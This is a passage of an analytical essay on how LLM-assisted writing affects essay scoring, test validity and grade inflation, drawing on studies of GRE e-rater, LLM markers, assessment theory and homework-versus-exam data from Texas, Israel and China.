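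Some of e-rater's measures are also cruder than their names suggest. "Development" is based on the average length of an essay's sections, but a long section can still contain very little. People who took the GRE in 2021 scored higher on this measure than GPT-4o, with roughly 73 words per section against 44. Zhong and colleagues don't report overall scores for these test-takers' essays, so we can't tell from their study whether the LLMs would have outscored them. The study does show that e-rater gave the LLM essays higher scores than they received from the raters it is meant to match.

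### What experienced markers hold back

The GRE raters gave the top mark of 6 to 6.5% of GPT-4o's essays, whereas e-rater gave it to 31.5%. The GRE guidelines require relevant reasons or examples for a 4, and an insightful position with compelling reasons or persuasive examples for a 6. Zhong and colleagues describe the LLM essays as almost faultless in language but shallow in meaning, and they think the raters noticed this.

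So experienced markers do limit how much good language can raise a score. But they didn't mark generic prose down much, since 61% of GPT-4o's essays still got a 5 or a 6. The BBC's *AI can beat university students, study suggests* describes an early test at the University of Reading, where researchers submitted ChatGPT's answers to psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students. On average, these answers scored half a grade boundary higher than real students' answers.

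Experienced markers also care about organisation, which, if anything, helps LLM text. In the Korean audit, paragraph structure contributed more to the gap than any criterion except spelling and register. Markers are more likely to mark LLM text down for its ideas, but the limit in the GRE study applies to old models that were given only the exam question and a word count. A student can ask a current model for a less obvious position or more specific examples.

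### Do LLMs favour LLM-written text?

Some teachers now use LLMs to mark work, and students use them to predict their grades. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, gave ChatGPT 50 first-year bioscience essays and the rubric that university staff had used. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, with four ways of prompting each. In seven of the eight combinations, ChatGPT's average overall mark was higher than the human average of 66.1, by as much as 7.3 points. It was 3.6 points below the human average when GPT-5.1 saw each essay in a new chat with only the rubric.

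ChatGPT also bunched the marks together. According to the researchers' statistical model, an essay that a human marked at 50 would get about 66 from ChatGPT, and one that a human marked at 80 would get about 67. Each essay had only one human marker, and errors in those marks would make the relationship between human and ChatGPT marks look somewhat flatter than it is, but they are unlikely to explain why it looks almost completely flat. A weak writer marked by ChatGPT might therefore get an inflated score even for an essay she wrote alone.

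Newer models have a similar problem. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays. The LLMs gave many of the best essays lower marks than human examiners did, and many of the worst essays higher marks. They also gave more credit than the examiners did for length, varied vocabulary and complex sentences. LLM proofreading makes vocabulary more varied, so a student who polishes her essay with one LLM would probably get a better mark from another.

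That would be a preference for certain features, whoever wrote the text. To find out whether LLMs favour LLM-written text in itself, researchers would need human and LLM marks for both student essays and LLM essays. Suppose an LLM gives student essays 5 points more than human markers do, and gives LLM essays 12 points more. The extra 7 points would suggest favouritism if human markers rated the two sets about equally. Otherwise, the bunching of marks alone could produce a difference. Kay and colleagues can't make this comparison because students probably wrote most of the essays in their sample themselves.

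*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* cites two studies of scoring by LLMs. Bevilacqua and colleagues found that LLM scoring systems tended to rate GPT-generated text more favourably than human writing. Wataoka and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text whose words are easy for a language model to predict. Zhong and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2 and found it much lower for LLM essays than for human ones. So LLM markers probably favour LLM-written text to some extent, but it is unclear how strongly current models do so.

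### Which criteria still separate writers?

In the main experiment in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, GPT-5-mini rewrote 1,375 student essays, and GPT-5 scored the originals and the rewrites. When GPT-5-mini was simply asked to "improve" the essays, the average quality score rose from 2.69 to 4.55 out of 6. The true improvement may be smaller, because one LLM was scoring another's work.

The researchers divided the original essays into three groups by cohesion, which is how well the sentences and paragraphs connect. The lowest group averaged 2.09 out of 5 and the highest 3.49. After rewriting, these groups averaged 4.07 and 4.12. A teacher would learn almost nothing about the original writers from the cohesion scores of the rewritten essays. The Korean results suggest that spelling and register scores would be just as uninformative, since LLM essays nearly always got full marks for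 both.

The overall quality scores were still spread out almost as widely as before (the SD went from 0.47 to 0.44), although the same students may not have had the highest scores. Essays varied slightly more than before in how many viewpoints they considered and how well they combined them.

Depth of argument depended on the prompt. The SD fell from 0.27 to 0.20 when the prompt asked GPT-5-mini to "improve" the essay, but rose to 0.37 when it asked the model to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and improve the logic.

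A teacher who wants to tell assisted essays apart should therefore give more weight to evidence, depth of argument and the handling of opposing views than to spelling or linking words. In the Korean audit, too, LLM essays scored well below full marks for depth of evidence and counterarguments. Their creativity scores were even further from full marks, but readers disagreed so much about creativity that giving it more weight would make the total less reliable.

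These criteria distinguish between essays better than between the students who wrote them. In the rewriting experiment, the average score for viewpoints was 1.62 for the original essays, 1.97 after the simple request and 3.43 after the prompt that asked for counterarguments. A student can type that prompt without being able to think of a counterargument herself. In an English course, the teacher can't solve this problem by ignoring grammar and vocabulary, because they are a large part of what the course is meant to teach.

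## Does an assisted score measure the wrong thing, or a different thing?

A teacher who reads an assisted essay is marking a mixture of the student's writing and the LLM's. The rough model used above for the top band can also show what the mixture does to the order and spread of a class's marks:

assisted score = (1 − w) × own ability + w × the LLM's level

Here w is the LLM's share of the text, and the other two terms are the average marks out of 15 that the student and the LLM would each get alone. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not come from any study.

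If w is 0.6 and the LLM's level is 11, a student whose own ability is 4 scores 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 11 = 8.2, and one whose ability is 12 scores 11.4. The gap between them shrinks from 8 marks to 3.2. The weaker student gains 4.2 marks, while the stronger one loses 0.6 because the LLM's level is below her ability.

This compression does harm because marks contain error. If they were exact, a teacher could stretch the scale out again. If ability has an SD of 3 and error an SD of 1.5, the reliability of unaided scores is 9 ÷ (9 + 2.25), or 0.80. With help, the SD due to ability shrinks to 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. If the error stays the same, reliability falls to 1.44 ÷ (1.44 + 2.25), or 0.39. If two students with abilities of 6 and 9 both write alone, the weaker one gets the higher mark about 8% of the time, assuming errors follow the normal curve. If both write with this much help, that rises to about 29%.

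Reliability probably wouldn't fall as far as 0.39. Markers disagree about assisted essays too, but a student's bad day affects the score less when an LLM writes most of the text. If all the error shrank as much as the ability differences did, reliability would stay at 0.80.

Real students also differ in how much help they take, which can reverse their ranking. A student with an ability of 4 and a w of 0.9 scores 10.3, beating a classmate with an ability of 9 who writes alone. Such differences can also raise reliability. Suppose half the class always uses a w of 0.3 and the other half always uses 0.9, regardless of ability, and the average ability is 8. Reliability then rises to about 0.58, because students' habits differ in a stable way. But students' own ability now explains only about 27% of the variance in scores, compared with 39% when everyone had a w of 0.6, so an exam board that monitored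 only reliability would wrongly conclude that its scores had improved.

### Where the inference breaks

Samuel Messick's 1989 chapter on validity, which Shepard's *Evaluating Test Validity* describes as a landmark, distinguishes two ways a score can fail. A test can leave out part of the construct, or it can let in construct-irrelevant variance. If the construct is unaided writing, differences in w are construct-irrelevant variance, and they put the student with an ability of 4 above the one with an ability of 9.

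Messick's term fits compression less well. When every student has the same w, the LLM adds no differences between them but removes some of the differences the teacher wanted to see. It may also leave out part of the construct, since an essay with LLM-corrected spelling no longer tests spelling.

The three steps from mark to writer described earlier (scoring, generalisation and extrapolation) come from Michael Kane's approach, which adds the decision as a fourth step and requires evidence for each. *Validation of educational assessments* gives rater training as an example of evidence for scoring, agreement between raters for generalisation, and a realistic context for extrapolation. In the model, scoring still holds, because 8.2 is a fair mark for the text. Generalisation gets weaker, because another essay written with the same help could easily put the class in a different order. Extrapolation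 to unaided writing fails even if generalisation is perfect, because the student with 8.2 would earn about 4 alone. The decision is also affected. If the school set a pass mark of 8 with unaided essays in mind, then with a w of 0.6, anyone whose own ability is above 3.5 can now expect to pass.

An assisted score is a poor guide to unaided work, and the reverse may also be true. Gui (2026), in *When the Target Domain Changes*, argues that unaided English tests may no longer be enough to show who is ready for university, because students there increasingly read, draft and revise with AI. Gui calls this mismatch "construct drift" and points out that the usual statistical checks could miss it, since markers can go on agreeing with each other while conditions outside the test change. The disagreement about allowing AI in writing tests is largely about which kind of work matters, assisted or unaided.

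### The case for testing unaided writing

Language testers have traditionally wanted to keep technology from affecting scores. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers checked whether familiarity with computers affected results on TOEFL and IELTS, two English tests that universities use for admissions, and hoped to find that it didn't. Xi (2025), in *Revisiting communicative competence in the age of AI*, reports that no large-scale language test let candidates use even a spelling or grammar checker in its writing section. The scoring scales are written for unassisted writing. The IELTS description of a Band 6 essay, for instance, mentions "some errors in spelling and/or word formation", most of which a checker would remove.

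One argument for this tradition is that candidates can be compared only if they had the same help, and the easiest way to ensure that is to give them none. A better argument, which Gui accepts, is that people need to know some English themselves to use AI well. A student has to know enough to notice when a translation is implausible, a summary is wrong or a revision has changed her meaning.

The tradition has never matched university life closely, though. Even before LLMs, students rarely had to write a coursework essay under a time limit with no sources, dictionary or chance to revise. Gui also cites studies in which test scores predicted university results inconsistently. At one British university, scores on the Duolingo English Test predicted some postgraduate outcomes, but the relationship was weaker or absent in some undergraduate groups. In another study, the relationship between IELTS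 or TOEFL scores and grades varied with the test and the subject. These findings are a reason to be cautious about unaided scores, but they don't show that assisted scores would predict any better. Gui lists a comparison of the two among the research still needed.

### The case for testing writing with AI

Xi, who works at the Hong Kong examinations authority HKEAA, wants to widen the construct. She argues that because people now use AI to communicate, the ability to communicate includes prompting an LLM, judging its output and changing it to suit the reader. On this view, a university that tests only conventional skills will not pick the applicants most likely to cope.

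She describes four attitudes that test designers can take to technology. "Outright rejection" treats it as a contaminant. "Forced acceptance" puts up with typing and reading on a screen because the test is on a computer. "Cautious acceptance" permits aids such as spellcheckers and online dictionaries, and "progressive embracing" makes skill with editing and generative tools part of what the test measures. Xi favours the last in principle but thinks it still looks far-fetched for large-scale tests. Her own recommendations depend on the level of the learners and on how much hangs on the result:

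| Stakes | Learners' level | Editing tools | Generative tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Yes | No |
| Low | Intermediate | Yes | Yes |
| Low | Advanced | Yes | Yes |
| High | Low | No | No |
| High | Intermediate | Yes | No |
| High | Advanced | Yes | Yes |

Even Xi, a leading advocate of assisted assessment, would keep chatbots away from beginners altogether, and from intermediate learners when the stakes are high. Tests for beginners concentrate on punctuation, capital letters and grammar, which a generative tool would supply. Xi also cites evidence that weaker learners struggle to use the sophisticated English that LLMs produce.

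If a test is meant to measure writing with AI, some of the score variance that looked irrelevant becomes relevant. A student shows the skill being tested when she scores higher because she spotted a bad paragraph and had the LLM redo it, but not when she scores higher because her parents pay for a better LLM. Xi therefore suggests giving every candidate the same tools and starting prompts, and logging the source of each part of the text.

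Gui develops a similar idea called "bounded AI mediation". In the example task, candidates write a short argument from two academic sources, with an assistant built into the test. The assistant can explain words, summarise paragraphs and point out incoherent passages, but it can't write a thesis statement or a full paragraph of argument. Candidates also receive an AI-generated summary containing two factual errors, which they have to find and correct using the source. Markers could give the essay and the errors found separate scores.

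This is a sensible design, but nobody has yet validated it, and Gui acknowledges that the limits on the assistant may be artificial. Outside the test, students have chatbots that will write the thesis statement and could often find the two errors. But if the test permitted those chatbots, it might have little left to measure. In the model, a w of 0.9 reduces the 8-mark gap to 0.8. Yan (2024), in *Harnessing AI and Translanguaging in Language Teaching and Assessment*, a talk mainly about tests in which people can mix languages, says one question test designers must answer is whether AI use affects the distinction between performance levels. Anyone who wants to certify skill at writing with AI has to show that people differ in that skill and that the differences persist across tasks and versions of the LLM.

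There is some evidence that writing with AI takes skill. The Jerusalem Post's *Writing with AI demands more thought from students, not less, study finds* (2026) describes a course at Iowa State University in which 38 undergraduates from 22 subjects learned to write with generative AI. One journalism student found that ChatGPT's opening sentences for news stories broke the rules of the genre. The student got more useful feedback after explaining the rules and asking ChatGPT to comment on an opening the student had already written. That fits the idea that the user's expertise matters, but the researchers analysed students' reflections and did not test whether their writing improved. In the Argentine experiment, better-educated participants wrote better prompts, but the gap in the resulting emails was small.

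Gui also notes that universities usually require English tests only of applicants from non-English-speaking backgrounds. If those tests began to cover prompting and checking AI output, international students would have to prove skills that native speakers wouldn't have to. Much of this isn't specific to English, so it would be fairer to assess it in everyone or leave it out of the language test.

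### Choosing the construct to fit the decision

In *Validity matters more than cheating*, Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) write that AI help "becomes unacceptable when it threatens validity", and reject the idea that it is right or wrong in itself. Whether it threatens validity depends on what the assessor wants to claim. A mark for an email written with an LLM could support the claim that the student can handle such emails at work, where the LLM will be available, but not that the student could write the email alone.

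Under Dawson and colleagues' approach, if a student's forbidden use of an LLM leaves the teacher unable to judge part of her work, she gets no credit for that part because she hasn't demonstrated the ability. They regard this as assessment rather than punishment. The approach still allows sanctions for persistent outsourcing, but the mark no longer depends on the teacher deciding how dishonest the student was.

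They also argue that institutions shouldn't make rules that students are likely to break, because teachers will then interpret the marks as if everyone had complied. The model partly supports this argument. Under a ban that half the class ignores, w might be 0 for the honest students and 0.9 for the others, which is the case where a student with an ability of 4 scores above one with an ability of 9. Permitting help openly might make students' use more similar and so reduce these reversals, while also compressing the scores. Neither policy gives the teacher a good measure of unaided writing, which requires conditions she can enforce.

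This view seems the most defensible of the three, but it is of little use until someone says what the mark is for. Dawson and colleagues call a submission valid if it represents the student's "actual capability", but that definition doesn't specify whether the student can use an LLM. Once a teacher decides that for a particular task, she is back to measuring either the unaided construct or the assisted one. Schools also often use one mark for several purposes. The Hong Kong school in the opening example might reasonably consider assisted work when it sorts pupils into classes, but hardly when it decides who needs more work on tenses.

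Measurement specialists disagree about whether validity covers how a score is used. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, thinks the word has come to cover two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should use it in a certain way. By his distinction, an assisted score could have a clear, well-supported meaning, such as "writes this well with this chatbot", and still be a bad basis for assigning grammar lessons. Dawson and colleagues count the consequences of an assessment as part of its validity. For a teacher, the difference is mostly in vocabulary, since she needs both kinds of evidence either way. Both camps could accept Gui's suggestion that score reports state what help the candidate had and which conclusions the evidence supports.

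### When English is only a barrier

When AI assistance narrows the gap between students' English, it ruins an English mark but can make a history mark more accurate. Suppose two students understand the causes of a war equally well and would each earn 12 out of 15 for their history. One writes English at level 12 and the other at level 5. If the language of the essay accounts for 30% of the marker's impression, the first student gets 12 and the second gets 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 5 = 9.9. Now suppose an LLM raises both students' English to 13 without changing the history. Both get 12.3. The gap of 2.1 marks disappears, as it should, because it came entirely from their English.

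The strongest fairness argument for permitting AI help is that help with the language could leave second-language writers more attention for their ideas. *Writing in the AI era* notes that many of these writers are learning how to argue in their subject while also coping with unfamiliar vocabulary and sometimes, as for speakers of Arabic or Thai, a different script. Older principles of testing support the argument. *Ethical turn in writing assessment* quotes the language tester Lyle Bachman's view that tests should give candidates the greatest opportunity to show their "best" performance. Dawson and colleagues treat fairness as part of validity, because an assessment that shuts some students out misrepresents what they can do, just as cheating does.

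The argument holds only if the LLM doesn't change the history in the essay, which is hard to guarantee. A student who asks for better English may also get a clearer line of reasoning or an extra piece of evidence. The earlier proofreading study found that LLMs sometimes change the meaning even when correcting short sentences. The Center for Assessment's *Generative AI and Cara's Other Favorite Accessibility Things* argues that generative AI meets the definition of assistive technology, as screen readers do. But the uses it mentions include synthesising and generating ideas, which are close to what a history essay is supposed to test, so calling a tool assistive doesn't settle whether it removes a barrier or does the task for the student.

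In an English course, an AI that corrects a student's English is doing the student's task. Bachman also wrote that the primary function of language tests is to give information about the candidate's language ability, and on that basis a low mark for weak English isn't unfair. Subjects such as law fall between these cases, because the exact wording is part of the argument. Teachers of these subjects have to decide how much of the language belongs to the subject before they decide how much help to allow.

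Easier access to good English may not make students equal participants. *Writing in the AI era* warns that students could meet the formal requirements of a course without gaining more control over the subject's ways of making meaning, so that AI makes inequality less visible in their texts but leaves the rest of it in place.

### A student who misses language support

Some universities test new students' English after admission to find out who needs help. *Exploring the dual impact of AI in post-entry language assessment* (Zhang, Erlam and Botelho de Magalhães, 2025) describes one such test, the University of Auckland's Diagnostic English Language Needs Assessment (DELNA). The university strongly encourages all first-year undergraduates to take it, and some faculties require it. Every doctoral candidate must take it, whatever their first language, which avoids the one-sided burden that worries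 Gui.

Students begin with a short computer-based screening. It has a vocabulary task and a timed "cloze-elide" task, in which they pick out words that don't belong in a passage. Those who do poorly go on to a two-hour diagnosis of their listening, reading and writing. Most of them write a commentary of 200 to 250 words on a table or diagram, and at least two people mark it. The programme then directs students with limited academic English to suitable support.

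Suppose a university let students do a writing task like this at home, marked it out of 15 and offered support to anyone who scored below 6. With the earlier figures (an average ability of 8, an SD of 3 and an error SD of 1.5), about 28 students in 100 would qualify if everyone wrote alone, and about 2 in 100 if everyone wrote with a w of 0.6. For a student whose own ability is 4, the chance of being offered support would fall from 91% to 7%.

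She would then start her degree with her English recorded as adequate. She might keep handing in good assisted coursework while following only part of her lectures and saying little in seminars. The first clear sign of trouble could be a supervised exam at the end of the semester, after the months when support would have helped most. Her LLM can only partly replace that support, because weak English will make it harder for her to tell when a summary is wrong. *Writing in the AI era* makes the similar point that students with limited proficiency often struggle to interpret what AI gives them.

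It is hard to say how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues raise academic integrity as a concern for such assessments, but their two trials tested the use of AI to write reading questions and mark essays. DELNA is a low-stakes diagnostic test, so students have less reason to inflate their results than in an admissions test. It also covers reading and listening, which could reveal a problem that assisted writing had hidden. The greater risk may be to students who skip an optional test. If their coursework reads well, their tutors have no obvious reason to send them for help.

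Better measurement would help such a student only if the support works. Shepard uses an example about placement to argue that actions based on scores need evidence beyond the accuracy of the scores. A university would therefore have to check both that its test identifies the right students and that those who attend language classes do better than similar students who don't.

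## Have school and university marks become less informative?

Universities and employers usually judge students by records that combine marks from many tasks, some done at home and some in an exam hall. Inflated essay marks distort these records more when homework carries more weight.

A rise in marks doesn't prove that they have become less informative, because marks lose information when they bunch together or when students' ranking changes, as in the earlier model, not when everyone's marks rise equally. A rise also doesn't prove that AI is to blame. Chirikov (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* that A grades at Harvard rose from 24% of all grades in 2005 to 60.2% in 2025, and most of those years came before ChatGPT.

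### Grades at a Texas university

Chirikov's data cover 507,076 enrolments in 319 courses at a large, selective public university in Texas, from the autumn terms of 2018 to 2025. To measure how exposed each course was to AI, he had an LLM list the tasks in its syllabus from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, and calculated what share of them were writing or coding. The average share was 24%, nearly all of it writing.

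Chirikov then applied a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of A grades goes from 42% to 54% in an essay-heavy history course, and from 40% to 44% in a course with no writing or coding. The share rose by 12 percentage points in the history course, but 4 of those may reflect something that raised grades everywhere, such as softer marking. The other 8 points are the estimated effect of AI. This works only if the share would have changed by the same amount in both courses without ChatGPT. Nobody can observe that, but Chirikov found no sign that grades were already rising faster in the more exposed courses before 2022.

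After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of writing and coding than in a course with neither, and the average grade rose by 0.12 more on a four-point scale. In three quarters of courses, writing and coding made up no more than about 36% of the tasks. The average was 24%, which gives an expected gain of about 3 points over a course with neither (0.24 × 13). Across all 319 courses, the average share of A grades rose from 44% in 2022 to 48% in 2025. Chirikov also describes the 13 points as a rise of about 30% on the 2022 level, which readers could easily mistake for the change in a typical course.

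Grades might have risen because students learned more with AI's help, or because stronger students moved into writing-heavy courses. In either case, grades should have risen in exam-based courses too. If students were handing in an LLM's work, the rise should be concentrated in courses where homework counts for a lot. In courses where work done at home counted for 30% of the grade (the median) or less, exposure to AI raised the share of A grades by 1.7 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In courses where it counted for more, the increase was 16.1 points larger (95% confidence interval about 4 to 29), so the direction of the difference is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

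This is good evidence of substitution, though it doesn't rule out real improvement in skills that only homework tests. A student who learned from a chatbot how to structure a long research essay would also get better grades mainly in courses with a lot of homework.

Chirikov also checked courses with many oral presentations, which LLMs are less able to do for a student, and found no significant rise in A grades. But the estimate of 6 points, with a confidence interval from about −12 to +24, is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for writing and coding.

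The spread of grades is a more direct measure of how informative they are. Within the most exposed courses, the standard deviation of grades fell by an estimated 0.09 points on the four-point scale, mainly because students who would have earned an A-minus or a B-plus now got an A. An employer comparing two graduates of such a course is therefore more likely to see identical grades. However, the spread narrowed about as much in courses where homework counted for little as in courses where it counted for a lot, so students using AI in place of their own work on homework probably doesn't explain all of the narrowing.

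### The same students in different courses

In *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2026) used the same method on about 37,000 students at a leading Israeli university. They compared courses in which at least 40% of the grade came from at-home coursework, at-home exams or presentations with courses in which at most 10% did. Because they could compare each student's grades across the two kinds of course, a change in who attended the university can't explain their results.

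Grades in courses where students could use AI rose relative to grades in other courses, by 0.9 points out of 100 in 2022–23 and by 1.3 points in 2023–24. Many students weren't using ChatGPT yet in the first year, and the researchers estimate that those who were gained about 3.5 points. The largest changes were at the bottom of the scale, where the probability of failing fell by about 30%. This fits earlier evidence that weaker students often gain most from assistance.

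Chirikov criticises this comparison because courses based on take-home work differ from exam-based courses in many ways, and the two may have adapted differently to the return to classrooms after the pandemic, which was under way when ChatGPT arrived. The criticism has some force, because when Hausman and colleagues matched each course open to AI with a similar exam-based one, the estimates fell to about 0.6 points in both years, too uncertain to rule out zero at the usual 95% level. The two studies also classify presentations differently. Hausman and colleagues count them as open to AI, and Chirikov does not. Both choices are defensible, because students can have an LLM write a presentation but must deliver it themselves.

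The Israeli data also include a more direct test of whether marks became less informative. After ChatGPT's release, students' rankings in the courses open to AI agreed less with their rankings in exam-based courses than they had before. This is what we'd expect if AI help with homework moved some students past others. In courses that standardised their grades, the average didn't rise significantly, but students who used more AI could still overtake those who used less.

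### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

University records rarely show homework and exam marks separately, but *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses both for 26,811 secondary students in one county in central China. The data cover weekly homework and monthly closed-book exams in up to nine subjects over 30 months, along with the time between downloading and submitting each assignment. In June 2025 the students reported the month they first used generative AI. About 80% had started by then, leaving the rest for comparison.

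The researchers compared the change in each student's marks after adopting AI with the change over the same months among students who never adopted it. Six to ten months after adoption, homework scores had risen by 18% and monthly exam scores had fallen by 20%. Both percentages are relative to the average score of students not using AI. The average time spent on an assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45.

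Before adoption, the students who went on to use AI had almost the same homework and exam marks as those who did not. The AI users now have higher homework marks but lower exam marks, so a teacher who saw only the homework would conclude that they were the better students.

Higher homework marks went with higher exam marks among students who didn't use AI, but with lower exam marks among AI users whose homework marks were above average. Homework times suggest that a very good homework mark in this group was a sign that the student had handed the work to AI. AI users with average homework marks spent about 62 minutes on an assignment, while those scoring 20% above average spent about 43.

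Strömberg and colleagues classify a student as outsourcing if she finishes her homework in under 50 minutes, which students without AI rarely did. After more than five months of use, 81% of AI users met this definition. The rest took about as long as students without AI, got similar exam scores and did somewhat better on homework. Making everyone spend an hour on homework might not restore their learning, because the students who took longer chose to do so and may have differed from the others in motivation, supervision at home or how they used AI.

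The losses differed by subject.

| Subject | Change in monthly exam scores after 6–10 months |
|---|---|
| Social sciences (average) | −27% |
| Science and mathematics (average) | about −22% |
| English | −17% |
| Chinese | −9% |

The two language subjects, which are closest to the writing discussed here, lost the least. The scores cover whole subjects, so they don't show how much students' writing changed. Students also reported using AI most often for mathematics (66%) and English (55%), and much of that homework would have been exercises with right answers rather than essays.

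### Objections to the Chinese results

Some coverage of this widely discussed study overstates its findings. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, writes that overall performance on the high-school entrance exam fell by 24%, but that figure is for students who had used AI for at least two years. The average loss among all AI users was about 7% on both the high-school and the college entrance exams. In an earlier version of the essay, *the 50 percent problem* (2026), Riley also wrote that half of all students outsourced their homework completely. The correct figure is half of those who had used AI for more than five months.

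Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, points out three limitations of the research: students reported their own AI use, the homework platform measured time only indirectly, and the paper gives little information about the quality of the exams. The researchers can partly answer the concern about self-reporting. Teachers had told students to look up the registration dates in their AI apps. If students had reported starting later than they did, their marks would have begun to diverge before the reported date, but this didn't happen. If students had reported starting earlier than they did, the effect would seem to take longer to appear, but its eventual size would be the same.

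A student who remembers doing badly in a certain term might wrongly remember it as the term when she started using AI, and this kind of error is harder to exclude. It could exaggerate the fall in exam scores, but it wouldn't explain why homework scores rose and homework times fell in the same months.

The school tests may have varied in quality, but the county also set common exams for all its schools, and AI users' scores on those fell by about 23%. External experts wrote and marked the entrance exams, on which students with two or more years of AI use scored 18% to 24% lower. Strömberg and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is weaker for the entrance exams than for the monthly exams, because most students took an entrance exam only once during the study.

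The size of the effect is the most serious reason for doubt. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes notes that the fall in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 SD, which is extraordinarily large for education research. A leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria, by comparison, found a gain of 0.31 SD. Part of the difference arises because the Chinese researchers averaged marks over seven to nine subjects. These averages vary less between students than marks in one subject do, so the same fall is a larger number of SDs. In mathematics alone, the fall was 0.84 SD, still more than twice the Nigerian gain.

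Demombynes suggests that some students may have started using AI because of an event that also hurt their schoolwork, such as their parents leaving to work elsewhere. Strömberg and colleagues reply that such events rarely have effects this large. Only five students who didn't use AI had their exam average fall by more than 20% over six months, whereas the average AI user's fell by about that much. Demombynes accepts that outside events can't explain the whole result, but thinks the true effect of AI could be somewhat smaller.

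This judgement seems fair, and the reply also shows how unusual the data are. The researchers estimate that the time saved on homework was only 5% or 6% of students' weekly study time, yet exam scores fell by a fifth. They suggest that practice is an especially productive way to study and that students who outsourced weekend homework probably outsourced other work too. Both explanations are plausible, but the study measured neither. Scores fell further among students who reported more AI use, from a 5% drop for those using it an hour a week or less to 30% for those using it five hours or more. That pattern fits a harmful effect of AI, but it could also arise if students who were already disengaging used AI more.

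We also can't tell from a single county how common the problem is. Its classes have 50 to 60 students, its education system is built around entrance exams, and the data end in June 2025. The estimated loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, which suggests that students or teachers were adapting. Since then, AI has become better at completing whole assignments with little input, so the loss may not have kept shrinking. The direction of the result is convincing, but we would need similar numbers from another school system before treating 20% as typical.

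### Strong students lost more

In the Chinese data, exam scores fell by 24% among students who had been in the top third before using AI, and by 16% among those in the bottom third. The entrance exams showed a similar difference. We might have expected weak students to suffer most without AI's help, because weak writers often gain most from it when markers score the assisted text.

Both percentages are relative to the overall average, not to each student's own score. If that average is set at 100, the SD is about 14, because 20% of the average equals 1.4 SD. Assuming scores are normally distributed, the top third would have averaged roughly 116 before the loss and the bottom third roughly 84. A loss of 24 points would then be about 21% of the top third's starting score, and a loss of 16 points about 19% of the bottom third's. So strong students lost more points, but both groups lost about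 a fifth of their starting score.

Either way, the gap between strong and weak students narrowed in the exams by about 8 points out of 32. Students took these exams without AI, so the marks correctly showed that their abilities differed less. Masking would be a separate problem in the homework marks.

A strong record from earlier years doesn't make a student's current homework trustworthy, because the students who outsourced had about the same earlier exam scores as those who didn't. A teacher who watched only the weaker students for signs of dependence on AI would miss the group whose scores fell furthest.

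### Three reasons for a gap between homework and exams

At least three different changes can produce a large gap between homework and exam marks, so the gap alone can't show that AI did the homework, although teachers often take it as evidence of this. The following averages, out of 100, are invented.

| Situation | Homework | Exam | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before LLMs | 75 | 70 | 5 |
| LLMs improve the homework; students learn as much as before | 90 | 70 | 20 |
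| Students learn less; LLMs keep the homework marks steady | 75 | 55 | 20 |
| Students work and learn as before; the exam is harder | 75 | 55 | 20 |

A researcher can use earlier marks to distinguish inflated homework from the cases in the last two rows, but not to tell those two apart. That requires either an exam of unchanged difficulty or a comparison group that sat the same exam without having used AI.

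*Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Wang, Xia and Ye, 2025) compares marks on unsupervised homework and supervised exams in mathematics classes at a university in Wenzhou, China. Every class averaged between 91 and 100 on homework, but final exam averages ranged from 49 to 79. The correlation between homework and exam marks was about 0.4 to 0.55 in business calculus, but only 0.27 and 0.39 in two classes of a more advanced calculus course. In linear algebra it ranged from −0.18 to 0.52. The correlation was no higher in classes that handed in handwritten solutions than in classes that submitted answers online, probably because students can copy out an LLM's solution by hand.

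The data are too limited to support Wang and colleagues' description of the low correlations as a collapse, or their view that the negative one is a sign that students who relied on AI most were the least prepared. The study has no marks from before LLMs, so nobody knows whether the correlations used to be higher. When almost everyone gets close to 100 for homework, small slips decide the ranking, and the correlation with anything else will be low whether students or AI did the work. The linear algebra classes also had only 25 to 30 students, so an observed correlation of −0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.2.

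Homework marks this close to the maximum are a poor guide to who will pass, whatever the reason they are so high. A teacher whose class averages 99.8 can't use those marks to find the students who need help.

The same study gives a clear example of the third explanation. In spring 2025, the linear algebra final mostly tested computation, and students' marks averaged about 28 points lower on the final than on homework. In the autumn, the final tested concepts, and the gap grew to about 47 points. Homework averages hardly changed and midterm marks rose slightly, so the new final is the most obvious reason for the wider gap. Wang and colleagues argue that conceptual questions expose work that students had handed to AI. That may be partly true, but conceptual questions are also harder for students who did all their own homework.

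In the Chinese schools, a change in the exams can't explain much of the gap, because students with and without AI sat the same county papers and only the AI users' scores fell. The rest is a mixture of inflated homework marks and lost learning. Inflation is the difference between a student's homework score with AI and what she would now score without it. Homework scores rose from 100 to 118. If unaided homework scores would have fallen as far as exam scores, to 80, the inflation is 38 points, which is the 18-point rise plus the 20-point fall. A teacher looking only at homework marks would see them level off after about six months and couldn't tell from them that the students had got weaker.

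The university records provide much less evidence about lost learning. Chirikov has final grades but no separate exam scores, so his results are consistent both with students learning the material and using an LLM to polish their essays, and with students learning nothing. Hausman and colleagues looked for later effects by comparing second-year students who had taken their introductory courses before and after ChatGPT came out. Those with AI experience scored about 0.9 points higher in second-year courses open to AI and about 0.5 points lower in exam-based courses. The researchers conclude that AI experience may undermine unaided skills, but the loss in exam-based courses has a standard error of 0.35 and could easily be due to chance.

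## Does writing with AI make the learner a better writer without it?

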